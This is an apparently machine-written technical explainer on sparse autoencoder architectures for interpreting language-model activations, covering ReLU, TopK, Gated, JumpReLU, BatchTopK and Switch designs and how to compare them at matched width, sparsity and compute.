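# Sparse autoencoder architectures for interpreting neural network activations, and how to compare them at equal capacity

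## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its capacity consists of

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers that the larger network has produced and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which consists of a direction and a coefficient for how strongly that direction is present in the vector. A feature is active when its coefficient is not zero. Researchers hope that a person can look at the inputs that activate a feature and state what they have in common, for instance that they are all in French or all mention a dog.

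Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by breaking its computation into parts. They became popular in the field in 2023, and the number of designs has grown since. A dense autoencoder has a single dictionary and scores every feature for every input. A modular autoencoder splits its dictionary into parts, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input. A fair comparison of the two requires equal capacity, but capacity consists of several quantities, which a designer usually cannot match all at once.

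### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers call the activation that passes from layer to layer the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a test bed, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units, called neurons, each output a single number.

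Neurons were the first units through which researchers interpreted deep networks, and early studies found that many of them closely aligned with recognisable concepts (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

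The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The network stores the first feature minus the second. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, this method recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear method recovers half, however rare the features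 are. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse and on a nonlinear step to read them. A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and provides the nonlinear step.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues say superposition occurs only if the feature directions overlap and a single procedure can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. The superposition hypothesis is also disputed. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that ordinary and mostly fixable faults had produced the classic polysemantic neurons. An autoencoder will fit a dictionary to the activations whichever side is right, so the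 accounting of its capacity does not depend on resolving the dispute.

### Encoding and decoding one vector

Write *x* for an activation with *d* numbers and *M* for the width, the total number of features in the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E has one row of *d* numbers for each feature. Multiplying a row by *x* gives that feature a score, the bias b shifts the score, and the function σ sets nearly all the scores to zero. The result is z, a list of *M* coefficients, where the width *M* is normally many times *d*. The decoder matrix D has one column of *d* numbers for each feature. This column, usually scaled to length one, is the feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus the offset c.

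Something has to keep z sparse. In the original recipe, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out before describing their own variant, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values times a constant λ. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also pushes every coefficient below the value it should have, a problem called activation shrinkage that several later dense designs were built to correct.

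The TopK autoencoder drops the L1 penalty. Its encoder keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. The designer therefore sets the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 penalty that number depends on λ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes TopK as currently the most popular choice, and most of the modular designs build on it.

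A toy example illustrates both. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary holds four features, pointing right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). The encoder rows use the same numbers, and there are no biases. The activation (4, −3) then scores 4 for right, −3 for up, −4 for left and 3 for down. ReLU keeps the 4 and the 3, and decoding gives 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, −1) = (4, −3), an exact reconstruction with two active features and an L1 penalty of 7λ. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 1 keeps only the 4, so it reconstructs (4, 0), with a squared error of 9.

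A fifth feature in the direction (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, the highest of the five. With *k* = 1, the autoencoder keeps only this feature and reconstructs 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4, −3) exactly. The wider dictionary describes the vector with one feature where the narrower one needed two, which is the main reason to want more width. With *k* = 2, the autoencoder also keeps the rightward feature, which scores 4. Because the two features overlap, it counts the rightward part twice and returns (8, −3), a squared error of 16. Training has to find encoder weights and biases that avoid this double counting, which is why the encoder has its own parameters instead of copying the decoder's.

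Choosing the best few directions for a given vector is an older problem called sparse coding. Solving it exactly means searching over every way of picking *k* of the *M* features, and no known method does that efficiently in general. The encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an encoder this simple may be unable to learn the solutions that sparse coding would find. They also note that, because coefficients cannot be negative, trained dictionaries often waste space by storing both a direction and its near opposite, as the toy dictionary does with right and left. The number of stored features can overstate what they can express, since Nelson and colleagues reckon that such pairs halve the dictionary's representational capacity.

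### Measuring the reconstruction

Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. It is useful only for comparing autoencoders on the same activations, because it grows with the number of dimensions and the scale of the activations.

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality independently of the activations' scale. It is one minus the ratio of the total squared error over a dataset to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the toy dataset consists of (4, −3) and (−4, 3), its mean is zero. With four features and *k* = 1, the squared errors total 18 and the squared distances total 50, so the explained variance is 1 − 18/50 = 0.64.

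Loss recovered concerns the language model's behaviour. The experimenter runs the model, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. If O is the model's original loss, R its loss with the reconstruction in place and A its loss with the activation deleted, then

loss recovered = (A − R) / (A − O)

Loss recovered also depends on how the activation is deleted. Some studies set it to zero and others set it to its average. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 11, loss recovered is 0.975. If setting it to its average raises the loss only to 8, the same autoencoder scores 0.96. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing figures based on different deletion methods. To avoid the problem, He and colleagues report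 the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction, which is 0.2 in this example.

An autoencoder can score high on explained variance but lower on loss recovered, or the reverse. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) trained dense TopK autoencoders at several points inside GPT-2, all with 24,576 features and *k* = 64. The autoencoder for layer 2's MLP output explained 0.999 of the variance but recovered only 0.888 of the loss, while the one for the same layer's attention output explained 0.919 of the variance and recovered 0.997 of the loss. The measures can differ because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the model may depend heavily on a direction along which they vary little. Explained variance can also miss the benefit of more active features. When He and colleagues compared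 autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with 80 and 160 active features, the larger number barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

Neither measure tests whether a feature has a meaning that anyone can state.

### The budgets of a single dictionary

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are called capacity in the study of superposition, most of which describe what a layer of the network can hold. For an autoencoder, capacity means the resources the designer uses, and six budgets matter. The size of each is given here for the dimensions Mudide and colleagues used in their main experiments, which were GPT-2 activations with *d* = 768 and a dictionary 32 times as wide, with *M* = 24,576.

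Width is the number of features the autoencoder stores, here 24,576. It is an upper limit on the number of distinct useful directions. The actual number may be lower, because some features may never be active and others may point in nearly the same direction. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million features in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were in use. Width is also not a count of the concepts in the network.

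L0 is the average number of features active per input. In a TopK autoencoder it equals *k*, here 32, while in the ReLU version it is determined by training. More active features nearly always improve reconstruction, so a comparison between autoencoders with different L0 is weak evidence about which architecture is better. L0 also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Shi and colleagues cite findings that a dictionary blends correlated concepts into one direction when it is allowed too few active features, and learns degenerate mixtures when it is allowed too many.

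In a standard design, the number of learned parameters rises in step with the width. Each feature has an encoder row and a decoder column of 768 numbers each, so the two matrices hold 2 × 24,576 × 768 weights, or about 37.7 million. Biases add about 25,000 more. The parameter count determines how much memory the dictionary takes up. Designs that share weights between features, or give each feature extra ones, have a different parameter count at the same width.

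The arithmetic per activation is a separate quantity. To encode one activation, the autoencoder multiplies every encoder row by *x*, which takes 24,576 × 768, or about 18.9 million, multiplications. Decoding can take far fewer, because only the 32 active columns contribute. If the software skips the zeros, it needs 32 × 768, or 24,576, multiplications. Mudide and colleagues explain that earlier work by Gao and colleagues had sped up every other step of training in this way, leaving encoding as the bottleneck. Modular designs aim to reduce the arithmetic of encoding. For training as a whole, Mudide and colleagues use a rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active weight per activation, or about 226 million here. Two autoencoders are FLOP-matched when they use the same number of FLOPs per activation, though their running times may still differ.

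For each input, the encoder scores a set of candidate features and picks the active ones from that set. In a dense autoencoder, all 24,576 features are candidates for every input, so there are about 2³⁴⁹ ways to choose 32 active features.

The last component of capacity is training data, the number of activations the autoencoder learns from. Mudide and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on 8,192 activations each, or about 820 million activations. With 32 features active per activation, the average feature is active about 1.07 million times during training. Other experiments stop much sooner. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained on ten million tokens and state that their comparison measures how quickly the designs learn early on, rather than how well they would eventually perform.

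### Routing among experts

Modular autoencoders take their main idea from mixture-of-experts language models, which replace the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects only a few experts for each token, so the model stores many more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) describes the standard router, which multiplies the activation by a small learned matrix with one row per expert, turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and selects the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability. This multiplication allows the router to be trained, because the selection step alone would give it no gradient. Designers often add a training term that rewards spreading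 tokens evenly across the experts, so that none goes unused. The idea of separate networks for separate kinds of input dates from 1991. Shazeer and colleagues made it a general-purpose layer in 2017, and in 2022 Fedus and colleagues simplified that to the Switch layer, which sends each token to a single expert. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a recent example, has 128 such experts in a layer and sends each token to eight.

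The same technique can be applied to a dictionary. Each expert is then a small autoencoder with its own encoder and decoder, and the router selects which of them to use for the activation. These experts contain features, whereas the experts in a language model contain neurons. Some later designs involve both kinds of expert.

### Dividing the dictionary

Suppose we divide the 24,576 features among 32 experts of 768 features each, and a router selects one expert per activation. The width and the 37.7 million weights stay the same, except that the router adds a matrix of 32 × 768 numbers, which increases the number of weights by less than 0.1%. L0 can stay at 32, but encoding now takes only about 0.6 million multiplications (768 × 768) plus 24,576 for the router, roughly one thirty-first as many as in the dense autoencoder. By the rule of thumb for training, the operations per activation fall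 from 226 million to about 7 million.

Using one expert per activation reduces the number of candidate features from 24,576 to 768. There are about 2¹⁸⁸ ways to choose 32 features within one expert, and about 2¹⁹³ across all 32 experts, compared with 2³⁴⁹ for the dense dictionary. Both totals far exceed the number of different sets that can occur in a training run of 820 million activations, which is at most 2³⁰, so neither autoencoder is close to running out. The more important difference is that the divided dictionary cannot activate two features together if they are in different experts. If one expert holds the feature for French and another holds the feature for legal language, a French contract can activate only one of them, unless one of the experts learns its own copy of the feature it lacks. Mudide and colleagues argue that some copying is unavoidable, because no division of the features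 into groups keeps together all the features that ever occur together. Copies use up width, so two dictionaries that store the same number of features can differ in how many distinct features they contain.

A designer can also use the saved arithmetic to add features. If each of the 32 experts has 24,576 features of its own, encoding takes about as much arithmetic as it did for the dense dictionary, and the autoencoder is 32 times as wide. Mudide and colleagues call a modular autoencoder FLOP-matched when it stores more features than the dense one for the same arithmetic. They call it width-matched when it does less arithmetic with the same number of features. The table compares both with the dense original, assuming that the router spreads 820 million training activations evenly.

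| Budget | One dictionary of 24,576 | 32 experts of 768, one open (width-matched) | 32 experts of 24,576, one open (FLOP-matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored features (width) | 24,576 | 24,576 | 786,432 |
| Active features (L0) | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 37.7 million | 37.7 million | 1.2 billion |
| Multiplications to encode, with router | 18.9 million | 0.6 million | 18.9 million |
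| Candidate features per input | 24,576 | 768 | 24,576 |
| Possible active sets | about 2³⁴⁹ | about 2¹⁹³ | about 2³⁵⁴ |
| Training activations that reach each feature | 820 million | 26 million | 26 million |
| Times an average feature is active in training | 1.07 million | 1.07 million | 33,000 |

The bottom two rows are easy to overlook because all three autoencoders train on the same data. In the width-matched case, each expert receives only one activation in 32, but its features compete with fewer others, so an average feature is active as often as in the dense autoencoder. In the FLOP-matched case, the same 820 million activations have to train 32 times as many features, so each feature gets on average a thirty-second as much training. A short run would therefore tend to put the FLOP-matched design at a disadvantage that a longer run might remove. If the experimenter instead holds total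 training arithmetic equal, rather than the number of activations, the width-matched autoencoder can train on about 31 times as much data as the dense one.

So a claim that a modular design beats a dense one "at equal capacity" is ambiguous unless it specifies which budget is equal. The FLOP-matched design could win because of its extra features rather than its routing. A loss for the width-matched design could be a reasonable tradeoff for using thirty times less compute, or a sign that the division separated features that belong together. Distinguishing these explanations requires a capacity-matched control, a comparison model with the same budget that lacks only the property being tested.

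Comparing autoencoders at equal capacity often takes more than one control. Bistras and Johnson built an autoencoder that stores 65,536 features, scores 4,096 of them for each token, and selects 32. Its dictionary is divided into parts that each serve one of the language model's own experts, and they wanted to know whether that alignment helps. They trained one comparison dictionary that stores 65,536 features and scores all of them for every token, and another that stores and scores only 4,096. The first scores sixteen times as many features per token as the original, and the second stores one-sixteenth as many. To match both counts, they had to keep the divided design and scramble which expert each part served from one passage of text to the next.

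## Dense autoencoders compared at equal sparsity, width and training cost

Two dense autoencoders are easier to compare than a dense one and a modular one, because neither has a router. But a new design can still look better only because it has a wider dictionary, more active features or more training compute. For example, the Gated autoencoder, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, takes more compute to train than the ReLU autoencoder they compared it with, so they gave the ReLU autoencoder a larger dictionary to compensate.

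### Shrinkage and gating

An L1 penalty keeps most coefficients at zero, but it also shrinks the others. In the earlier example, the activation is (4, −3), with one feature pointing right and another pointing down. Coefficients of 4 and 3 reconstruct it exactly, so with λ = 1 the loss is just the penalty, 7. Reducing both coefficients by 0.5 gives a reconstruction of (3.5, −2.5), with a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 6, for a total loss of 6.5. Training therefore leads to the smaller coefficients, even though the same two features are active. For a feature at right angles to the other active ones, the loss is lowest when the coefficient is λ/2 below its correct value. Raising λ to reduce the number of active features worsens this effect, which is called activation shrinkage.

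*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures shrinkage by dividing the average squared length of the reconstructions by their average dot product with the original activations. The ratio is 1 without shrinkage, and 18.5/21.5 = 0.86 in the toy example. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, it was 0.77 for a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 10 and 0.87 for one with an L0 of 46.

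The underlying problem is that a ReLU encoder uses one number for two purposes. Whether the number is above zero determines whether the feature is active, and its size determines how strongly. Only the decision about which features are active needs a penalty. The Gated autoencoder therefore calculates the two separately. If *s* is the product of a feature's encoder row and the activation (after subtracting the decoder's offset), then

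g = 1 if s + b₁ > 0, otherwise 0

z = g × ReLU(a·s + b₂)

The gate g switches the feature on or off, and the right-hand factor sets its coefficient. Both use the same encoder row, so compared with a ReLU autoencoder, each feature needs only two more learned numbers, a scale *a* and a second bias.

The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training it. The designers apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of s + b₁, but on its own this would close every gate. They therefore add a third term to the loss, the error of an auxiliary reconstruction that uses the positive gate scores as coefficients. This term passes through a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without fitting the dictionary to shrunken coefficients. The auxiliary reconstruction does shrink, but it is used only during training.

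An ordinary training step encodes once and decodes once, and each takes about the same amount of computation. The auxiliary reconstruction adds a second decoding, which increases computation by 50% at equal width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since much of the actual running time goes into producing the language model's activations or reading them from disk. Software that skips zero coefficients would reduce the overhead further, because most gate scores are zero too.

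### What remained after widening the baseline

To equalise training compute, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baseline 50% more features than the Gated autoencoder, at most sites 196,608 compared with 131,072. Two passes over the larger dictionary take as much compute as three over the smaller one. The larger dictionary gave the baseline an advantage in both width and parameter count. They trained both designs with several values of λ on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and compared the curves of loss recovered against L0.

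The Gated autoencoder still needed about half as many active features at many sites. The table pairs autoencoders from layer 20 of Gemma-7B that recovered nearly the same share of the loss.

| Site in Gemma-7B, layer 20 | ReLU, 196,608 features: L0 | Loss recovered | Gated, 131,072 features: L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| MLP output | 56.8 | 87.23% | 24.4 | 87.81% |
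| Attention output | 32.6 | 85.95% | 14.8 | 85.85% |

The high percentages for the residual stream make the autoencoders look better than they are, because deleting that activation raises the model's loss so much, from 2.54 to 19.6. An autoencoder can recover 97% of that increase and still leave the loss at 3.03.

Extra width helps a baseline only if the added features are alive after training, meaning that they still activate on some inputs. In the residual stream pair above, 88% of the baseline's features were alive, which gave it about 174,000 live features to the Gated autoencoder's 128,000. At layer 27, the baseline with the best loss recovered had only 3% of its features alive, or about 6,000. It recovered 62% of the loss with an L0 of 63, while a Gated autoencoder with about 37,000 live features recovered 82% with an L0 of 17. That gap is partly due to the baseline's failure to train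 properly, so the layer 20 results are better evidence for the Gated architecture.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained ReLU autoencoders, froze all their directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This corrected the shrinkage but left most of the gap to a Gated autoencoder of the same width. They also replaced both designs' encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower search that comes closer to the best choice of features from a given dictionary. The Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, though the best ReLU dictionary came close to the best Gated one. Much of the gain seems to come from an encoder that better detects which features are present. The researchers and their colleagues also rated 342 features without knowing which design each came from, and found the two designs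 about equally interpretable.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Because its two calculations share an encoder row, a Gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a JumpReLU activation, which leaves scores above each feature's threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A feature's score can be slightly positive on inputs where the feature is absent. With ReLU, the only way to remove these false positives is to lower the bias, which also reduces every correct coefficient. With JumpReLU, raising the threshold removes them without changing the scores that remain above it.

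Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly. Their loss adds a penalty of λ for each active feature regardless of its size, so shrinking an active coefficient doesn't reduce the penalty. The number of active features changes in jumps and has no ordinary gradient, but they estimate one from scores close enough to the threshold that a small shift would switch the feature on or off. The method uses a single encoding and decoding pass, so no correction for training compute is necessary. They compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on Gemma 2 9B. At any given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated, even though Gated used more training compute at equal width. JumpReLU matched TopK or did slightly better.

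With JumpReLU, L0 depends on λ, so reaching a particular L0 takes trial and error. TopK sets L0 exactly but forces every token to use the same number of features. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which fixes only the average. It keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores across a batch of *n* activations, so some tokens get more than *k* features and others fewer. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active features per token ranged from 1 to more than 80. After training, a single threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's active features no longer depend on the other tokens.

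With equal width and equal average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B activations better than TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at *k* = 16, the smallest *k* of the three. Bussmann and colleagues also criticise the evaluation in *Jumping Ahead*. They say it compared autoencoders whose L0 differed significantly, because it picked the JumpReLU autoencoders closest to each target L0.

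### Why L0 has to match closely

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) introduces a design that starts from a trained JumpReLU autoencoder, and calibrates each new autoencoder to within 1% of the original's L0. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features and an L0 of 19, the squared error was 3.34 for JumpReLU and 3.32 for the new design. Raising the L0 to 38 reduced the error to 2.62 for both. Over that range, each additional active feature lowers the error by an average of about 0.04, twice the difference between the designs at an L0 of 19. Comparing JumpReLU at an L0 of 20 with the new design at 19 could therefore have reversed the result, so the L0 values need to match closely.

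The training L0 also affects which dictionary an autoencoder learns. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit to select about 30 features per activation, the best ReLU dictionary had been trained at an L0 of about 100. Dictionaries trained at an L0 close to 30 did worse.

Some comparisons start from much larger mismatches in sparsity. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They tested whether illegal moves are easier to detect from the size of the change in an autoencoder's coefficients between consecutive moves than from the same measure on the raw activations. They tried eight architectures, including ReLU, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK, all with 8,192 features for 512-dimensional activations. At each architecture's default settings, L0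 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808.

To match the architectures on sparsity, Cao and colleagues first found the best-scoring configuration of each, averaging four measures of how well it reproduced the activations and the state of the board. These eight configurations had a mean L0 of 219.16, which became the common target. For each architecture, they then chose the available autoencoder with the L0 closest to the target, regardless of its score. The selected autoencoders had L0 values from 184 to 260, so the largest was 1.4 times the smallest, down from more than 50 times.

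Large differences remained, including in how well an autoencoder's features can jointly reconstruct the board. This test labels each feature with the facts about squares that it reliably predicts, then rebuilds each position from the labels of the active features. The F1 score combines the share of these predictions that are correct with the share of the facts they cover, and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight autoencoders, so equal width and similar L0 do not guarantee equally informative features. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because five of the autoencoders came from an earlier project and had trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised ones.

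The choice of target also matters. An L0 of 219 is more than two-fifths of the activation's 512 dimensions and would put an architecture that works best with 40 active features at a disadvantage. Measuring each architecture over a range of L0 values, as the Gated study did, avoids choosing a single target but requires many more training runs.

Even when autoencoders are closely matched, their ranking can depend on the metric. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several designs on Pythia-160M with 3,072 features and an L0 of 31 or 32. The ReLU autoencoder explained 0.84 of the variance, TopK 0.90 and BatchTopK 0.91. However, the ReLU dictionaries were more consistent across training runs from different random starting points than those of the other two designs. The ReLU dictionaries also contained 247 duplicate features, compared with 15 for TopK and 13 for BatchTopK. Another design uses matching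 pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained 0.96 of the variance but had 874 duplicates, more than a quarter of its dictionary. It also scores the features repeatedly for each activation, so matching width and L0 did not match the amount of computation.

### What a wider dictionary adds

A wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0, but not all of the extra features represent something new. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*'s tests of JumpReLU at an L0 of 19, widening the dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 features reduced the squared error from 3.34 to 2.69. The share of features that activated at all on the evaluation data fell from 62% to 22%, so a dictionary sixteen times as wide had fewer than six times as many features in use. Some of the extra features also come from feature splitting, in which several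 specific features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask tried to distinguish features that add new information from those that split existing features. They trained eight ReLU autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features at the same point in GPT-2. They then matched each feature to the one in a smaller dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 879 resembled a feature in the smallest, with a similarity above 0.7, and 657 did not. One of the 657 activated on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour, at 0.35,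 responded to words like "suggest" and "note".

Bussmann and Leask inserted the features into the small autoencoder one at a time, and 628 of the 657 new features reduced the reconstruction error. Most of the similar ones (598 of 879) increased it, because they duplicated information the small autoencoder already represented. Replacing a broad feature with its narrower relatives, instead of adding them, usually raised the error a little but reduced L0. So some of the extra width improves reconstruction, and some of it makes the representation sparser.

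Bussmann and Leask then built combined autoencoders. They started with the smallest dictionary and went through the larger ones in order, adding each feature whose similarity to every feature already collected was below 0.7, and then retrained the decoder. A combined autoencoder with 40,214 features had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 98,304. The dictionaries used to build it had slightly fewer features in total than the ordinary one, so training them took a similar amount of compute, not counting the decoder retraining.

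The comparison was unequal in L0, however. A combined autoencoder with 10,485 features had an L0 of 109.7, while an ordinary one with 12,288 features had about 44. The method adds new features but not the narrower ones that would reduce L0. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that an ordinary autoencoder with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a higher L0 and a lower error. The comparison therefore lacks a control, an ordinary autoencoder with about 10,000 features and an L0 of about 110. They reply that L0 mainly stands in for interpretability, and that the combined features activate on the same examples as before. That is a fair defence of the individual features, but understanding a particular activation would still require reading about 110 of them instead of 44.

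### Features that persist as the dictionary grows

If widening a dictionary kept replacing broad features with narrow ones, two dictionaries of different sizes would have little in common. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that they should have a lot in common. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms, and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, provided that it has the right number of active features and comes close enough to the lowest possible error. The theorem guarantees recovery of an atom if

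p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the fraction of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these fractions for all atoms less common than the *m* most common ones, *m* is the width, and C is a constant. A wider dictionary leaves out less, so T(m) falls and the guarantee covers rarer atoms.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and even with C = 1 the theorem covers only about the 64 most common atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 features, and about 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion of the atoms in simulations.

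They tested the prediction with TopK autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger autoencoder. At a width of 4,096 features, 73% were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69% for Nvidia's Nemotron.

This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because the two studies calculate different proportions. Bussmann and Leask count how many of the larger dictionary's features resemble something in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues count how many of the smaller dictionary's features survive in the larger ones. The 2,974 persistent Gemini features are 73% of a dictionary of 4,096 but would be only 2% of a dictionary of 131,072, so a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's features and still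 consist mainly of others.

Peng and colleagues increased *k* with width, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest, so they also ran controls with *k* = 128 in the smaller dictionary. The table shows the share of Gemini features with a match in each comparison.

| Comparison | Width 4,096 (k = 32) | Width 32,768 (k = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Same width and k, different random start | 87.0% | 54.5% |
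| Same width, k raised to 128 | 72.0% | 50.3% |
| Every larger dictionary | 72.6% | 48.5% |
| Every larger dictionary, with the smaller one's k raised to 128 | 58.7% | 39.3% |

Persistence fell when the smaller dictionary had more active features, though for Nemotron at 32,768 features it rose from 39% to 42%. The control is not perfectly matched, because the larger dictionaries kept their original settings and some still had *k* = 64. At a width of 4,096, changing *k* altered the features considerably more than changing the random start.

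The theory also offers an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose every pet is a cat or a dog, and a dictionary has room for only two pet features. The best two are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no feature is active for pets in general. A dictionary with room for three can store "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but each animal then needs two active features instead of one. A dictionary that is wide enough but has too small an L0 may therefore still split features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise derives splitting from the training objective, which favours features that can switch off independently.

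Peng and colleagues found this pattern in a Gemini feature for words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, it activated on 96% of words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features in the dictionary, it activated on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over, and with 131,072 it activated on 95%. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too low an L0, in which case wide ordinary dictionaries might reduce the need for designs with a built-in hierarchy, such as Matryoshka autoencoders. They have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, which most comparisons in this field use.

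Bussmann and Leask's results mean that two dictionaries of the same size can split their features differently between new information and finer distinctions, so error and L0 have to be considered together. Peng and colleagues' theory implies that two good designs of the same width should agree on the common features and differ mostly on the rare ones, so a test built around common concepts would miss those differences. In their random-start control, two runs of the same design with 32,768 features shared only 54.5% of them, so a similar overlap between two architectures would not be evidence that the architectures differ.

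If the theory is right, the appropriate L0 may rise with width, so comparing dictionaries of different widths at the same L0 could put the wider one at a disadvantage. This applies especially to FLOP-matched modular autoencoders, which are much wider than the dense autoencoders they are compared with.

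## Switch autoencoders: one learned router, matched two ways

Widening a dense dictionary improves its reconstructions, but each added feature requires computation on every activation, even if the feature is almost never active. Mudide and colleagues designed the Switch autoencoder to widen the dictionary without computing every feature for every activation. It divides the dictionary among several small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and a learned router sends each activation to one of them. In their comparisons, it outperformed dense autoencoders that used the same amount of computation, but did worse than the best dense autoencoders of the same width.

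### Why scoring dominates the cost

Training a sparse autoencoder involves six main computations. Two are forward passes, in which the encoder scores the features and the decoder builds the reconstruction. The other four calculate gradients for the encoder, decoder, coefficients and offset. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) skip the zero coefficients in five of the six computations, which in theory reduces total compute by up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass can't skip any features, because it must score all of them to find the *k* largest scores.

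Gao and colleagues found that this step took much of the remaining compute and that storing the scores took much of the memory. Even for GPT-2, a batch of 8,192 activations and a dictionary of 24,576 features produce about 201 million scores, more than five times the number of weights in the autoencoder. Their largest dictionary, trained for GPT-4, had 16 million features. They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so the problem is worse for the large models that researchers most want to study.

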